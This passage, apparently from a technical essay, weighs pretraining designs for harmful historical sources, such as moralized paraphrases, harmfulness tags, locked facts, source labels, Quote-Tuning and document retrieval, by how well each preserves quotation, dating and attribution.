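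Maini and colleagues compared tagging during pretraining with tagging only during fine-tuning. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, the model with tags in pretraining fulfilled about 8% of harmful requests, while the model with tags only in fine-tuning fulfilled about 30%. They also compared markers at 3%, 5% and 10% of the text's length, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

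The comparison probably overstates the effect of the tags. The second model had standard pretraining, while the first seems to have trained on the rewrites, refusals and moral education as well. Those alone had reduced attack success to 20.0%, so the further drop to about 8% is a better estimate of the combined effect of the tags and Safe Beam Search.

Tagging keeps the author's words in the corpus but inserts markers between them. If each position has a 5% chance of a marker, only about 8% of 50-token passages contain none (0.95^50). A model might learn to skip the markers when it quotes, but nobody seems to have tested this. Putting markers only at the beginning and end of a passage would leave its wording uninterrupted.

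Safe Beam Search is a bigger problem for quotation. Suppose a historian asks for a line from a tagged manifesto, and the exact line is one of four candidates. It is probably one of the continuations most likely to lead to the marker, so the search may discard it even if the model gives it by far the highest probability. The historian would then get a milder sentence presented as a quotation. A developer could avoid this by switching the search off for approved researchers.

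### Locking the facts

A developer who still prefers to rewrite can protect the details. Software first lists the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the source. The generator model has to include each one unchanged, and the software rejects any rewrite that omits or changes one.

An invented record reads, "Circular 14, May 3, 1921. District Secretary Hollis to all wardens: 'The hill families are a contagion and must be gone by harvest.' The order applies to 212 households." The software locks the circular's number, the date, Hollis's name and title, the quotation, and the number of households.

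| Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| Long ago, an official wanted some families to leave their homes. This was cruel. | Rejected, because all five details are missing |
| In Circular 14, of May 3, 1921, District Secretary Hollis wrote: "The hill families are a contagion and must be gone by harvest." The order applied to 221 households. | Rejected, because 212 has become 221 |
| In Circular 14, of May 3, 1921, District Secretary Hollis condemned the slogan "The hill families are a contagion and must be gone by harvest." The order protected 212 households. | Accepted, although it reverses Hollis's position |
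| In Circular 14, of May 3, 1921, District Secretary Hollis told all wardens: "The hill families are a contagion and must be gone by harvest." The order applied to 212 households. Comment: Comparing people to a disease makes their expulsion look like public health. | Accepted |

The third rewrite passes because the software checks only whether the details are present. A person or a strong model still has to check who said what and whether the writer was for or against it.

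The software could prevent the error in the second rewrite by replacing 212 with a placeholder and restoring the number afterwards. This works for numbers and dates but not for quotations, because the generator needs the quoted words to explain them.

Rewrites of documents with many details fail more often. If the generator keeps each detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a rewrite with five details passes 59% of the time (0.9^5) and needs 1.7 attempts on average. With 20 details, it passes only 12% of the time and needs about eight attempts. A developer who dropped every document that kept failing would lose the most detailed records. A better approach would be to split long documents, or to use an annotated original when the rewrites keep failing.

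Locking quotations also conflicts with most of the *Safety Pretraining* prompts, which require every sentence to be safe in isolation. A developer could relax this rule for quotations whose speaker is named in the same sentence. If that is unacceptable, locking only names, dates and numbers would still help a model date documents.

### Rewarding a faithful generator

Rejected rewrites waste computing time, so it makes sense to train the generator to produce fewer of them. Faithfulness rewards worked well for SynPro, but they would need changes to suit moral commentary.

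RePro (Yu and Xiong) rewards a rewrite for meeting three conditions. It must have a BERTScore of at least 0.65 against the source, have the same structure according to a judge model, and be at most 1.25 times as long. If length is counted in words, a rewrite of Hollis's circular could have at most 36, and the good rewrite above exceeds that, mostly because of its comment. The structure condition would also penalize a generator for turning a web page into a conversation between a parent and a child.

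The effect of the similarity condition depends on how the developer uses the score. BERTScore usually combines two averages, one for how well the rewrite's words match the source and one for how well the source's words match the rewrite. Suppose half of a rewrite restates the source, with an average match of 0.9, and the other half is moral commentary, with an average match of 0.5. The first average is then 0.7. The second is still 0.9, because the whole source is there. The usual formula gives:

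2 × 0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.79

The commentary lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.79, still above the 0.65 that RePro requires. These matches are invented, but they show that a paraphrase can include commentary and still reach a pass mark. If the reward instead rose with every gain in similarity, training would push the generator to remove the commentary.

SynPro has a better approach for this task. Questions and answers look nothing like the page they come from, so Yu and Xiong trained a small judge model to check whether they are faithful to it. For moralized paraphrases, the generator could write the account of the source and the moral comment as separate parts. The judge would compare only the account with the source, and a second check would look for comments that attribute the lesson to the source's author.

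### Source labels

A model can learn a fact accurately without being able to name the document it came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by giving every training document an identifier. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and used them to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and name its source, and tested it on the other half.

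An identifier at the beginning or end of each document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to individual facts. With the identifier after every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But this made the training text about 80% longer, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier also worked reasonably well.

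Training software often packs several documents into one sequence to save time. Khalifa and colleagues found that this led the model to link identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, so they had to block attention between documents. A developer who adds source labels to moral lessons would need to do the same.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from invented biographies to more realistic documents and used titles as labels. The table shows the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations that were correct.

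| Training | Wikipedia | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training on the documents | 20.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end | 24.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after every fact | 20.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active Indexing | 30.9% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

For Active Indexing, other language models wrote two kinds of practice questions. Some named a document and asked about its contents. Others asked about a subject, with answers that cited the titles supporting them. This practice text was about seven times as long as the original corpus. In a separate test, simply repeating the documents instead made the model much better at naming a document when it had the full text, but slightly worse at citing it when answering a question.

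Wikipedia was easier to cite, even without extra training, partly because its titles often name the subject of the question. Archive documents rarely have such titles. Even with Active Indexing, about two-thirds of the citations to scientific papers were wrong. The software restricted the model to real titles, so it couldn't invent a document, but it could still name the wrong one. A historian could use such citations as leads but couldn't rely on them as references.

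The moral education articles already come with their sources' web addresses, but these results suggest that pasting each address at the end of its article would help little. A label should also state whether the text is an original or a paraphrase. Without this information, a model could cite a manifesto for a sentence the generator wrote.

### Training a model to quote

Prompts can make a model quote a little more, but pressing for a quotation can also make its answers less accurate. Weller and colleagues tested several prompts on ChatGPT in 2023, using questions people had typed into Google. "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised the average QUIP score from 32.8% to 34.3%, and the share of correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. A prompt that introduced the answer as a direct quote from Wikipedia raised the QUIP score to 33.8% but lowered the share of correct answers to 27.6%.

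Zhang and colleagues got a much larger effect by training Llama 2 to prefer whichever of its own answers quoted the most, a method they call Quote-Tuning. They compared only answers of similar length, so that training wouldn't simply make the model's answers longer. On the same kind of Google question, the trained model's QUIP score was 54.5%, compared with 36.2% for an "according to" prompt and 50.4% for picking the best of 32 answers.

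In one example, the question was who had won the most MVP (most valuable player) awards in American professional basketball. The original model wrongly named LeBron James. After Quote-Tuning, it gave the right answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, in words that largely came from Wikipedia.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a model must learn to quote from a high-quality, low-risk corpus, and an archive of propaganda is neither. A developer could reward quotations from such an archive only when the answer also names the right speaker and document. But neither prompting nor Quote-Tuning can recover wording the model never learned, so they help little once a pipeline has paraphrased every copy.

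Two studies from 2026 measured how well models quote from a text in the prompt, which should be easier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models support medical claims with exact quotations. Three lightweight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, failed to do so for over 40% of their claims, while the other models mostly did well. Some failures were formatting errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often put the quotation in the claim instead of the citation.

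The other study, *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), had models draft education plans that quoted parents' concerns. Fine-tuning raised one model's share of exact quotations from 25.0% to 81.0%. Without this training, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0% and GPT-5.4 only 46.9%. The test covered just ten interviews, and the prompt asked for concerns in the parents' own words without saying that the quotations had to be exact. A low score may therefore reflect only a loose interpretation of the prompt, so it would help to ask explicitly for exact words when they are needed.

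### Fetching the document

When the wording matters, the safest design is to keep the originals in an archive and retrieve them on request. The model can choose a passage and software can insert it, so the model cannot alter the wording. The developer can also restrict access to the archive or withdraw a document without retraining the model.

Search makes recall mostly unnecessary for exact quotation, as long as it finds the right document. Huang and colleagues compared citing from memory with citing fetched documents. Memory did better when the search was poor and fetched documents did better when it was good, but combining them generally gave the best results. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. If it never learned that *Sonderbehandlung* was a code word for killing, it may not search for the term.

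Many famous texts probably survive the pipeline because so many other pages quote them, which is another argument for leaving it alone. But the pipeline may rewrite those pages too, and the surviving copies may be wrong, like the "special treatment" in the English text of the Eichmann judgment. Obscure testimony lacks this protection because few other pages quote it.

### Choosing a design

Only the two attack success rates in this table come from direct tests. The other entries are judgments based on the evidence above.

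| Design | Quotation | Dating | Characterization | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moralized paraphrase alone | Mostly lost | Dates at risk | The lesson may pass for the source's own view | 20.0% attack success, with refusals included |
| Original beside its rewrite | Kept | Kept | Good if labels separate the texts | Exposure to harmful text |
| Annotated original | Kept | Kept, with corrections in the notes | Probably the best | Exposure to harmful text, but always with commentary |
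| Harmfulness tags | Interrupted, and Safe Beam Search may suppress it | Mostly kept | Little help | About 8% attack success, with the search and probably the rewrites |
| Locked facts | Kept if locked | Kept | Needs a separate check | Depends on which quotations are locked |
| Faithfulness reward | Not guaranteed | Probably better | Probably better | Unknown for moral text |
| Source labels | No direct help | Little direct help | Can lead a user to the document | Probably little effect |
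| Training to quote | Better, if the model learned the text | Little effect | Little effect | Depends on the corpus |
| Fetching the document | Best | Best | Depends on the model | The developer can restrict access |

Developers can combine most of these designs. For example, a developer could train a model on annotated originals with the most dangerous passages removed, and keep the complete documents in a restricted archive. The best combination depends on who will use the model.

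| Use | Suggested design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting or dating a known document | Fetch it, and have software insert the passage | The answer doesn't depend on recall |
| Finding obscure documents | Annotated originals with source labels, plus search | The model can suggest leads that a search would miss |
| Content moderation | Annotated originals, plus a current glossary | Moderators need both the coded term and its meaning |
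| Research on the language of the sources | An unaltered archive, with the model used only for searching | Any rewriting would change the data |
| A general chatbot | Rewrites with locked facts, plus fetched documents for quotations | Names and dates survive with less exposure to propaganda |
| A chatbot for children | Moralized paraphrases with locked names, dates and numbers | Children rarely need the exact words of propaganda |
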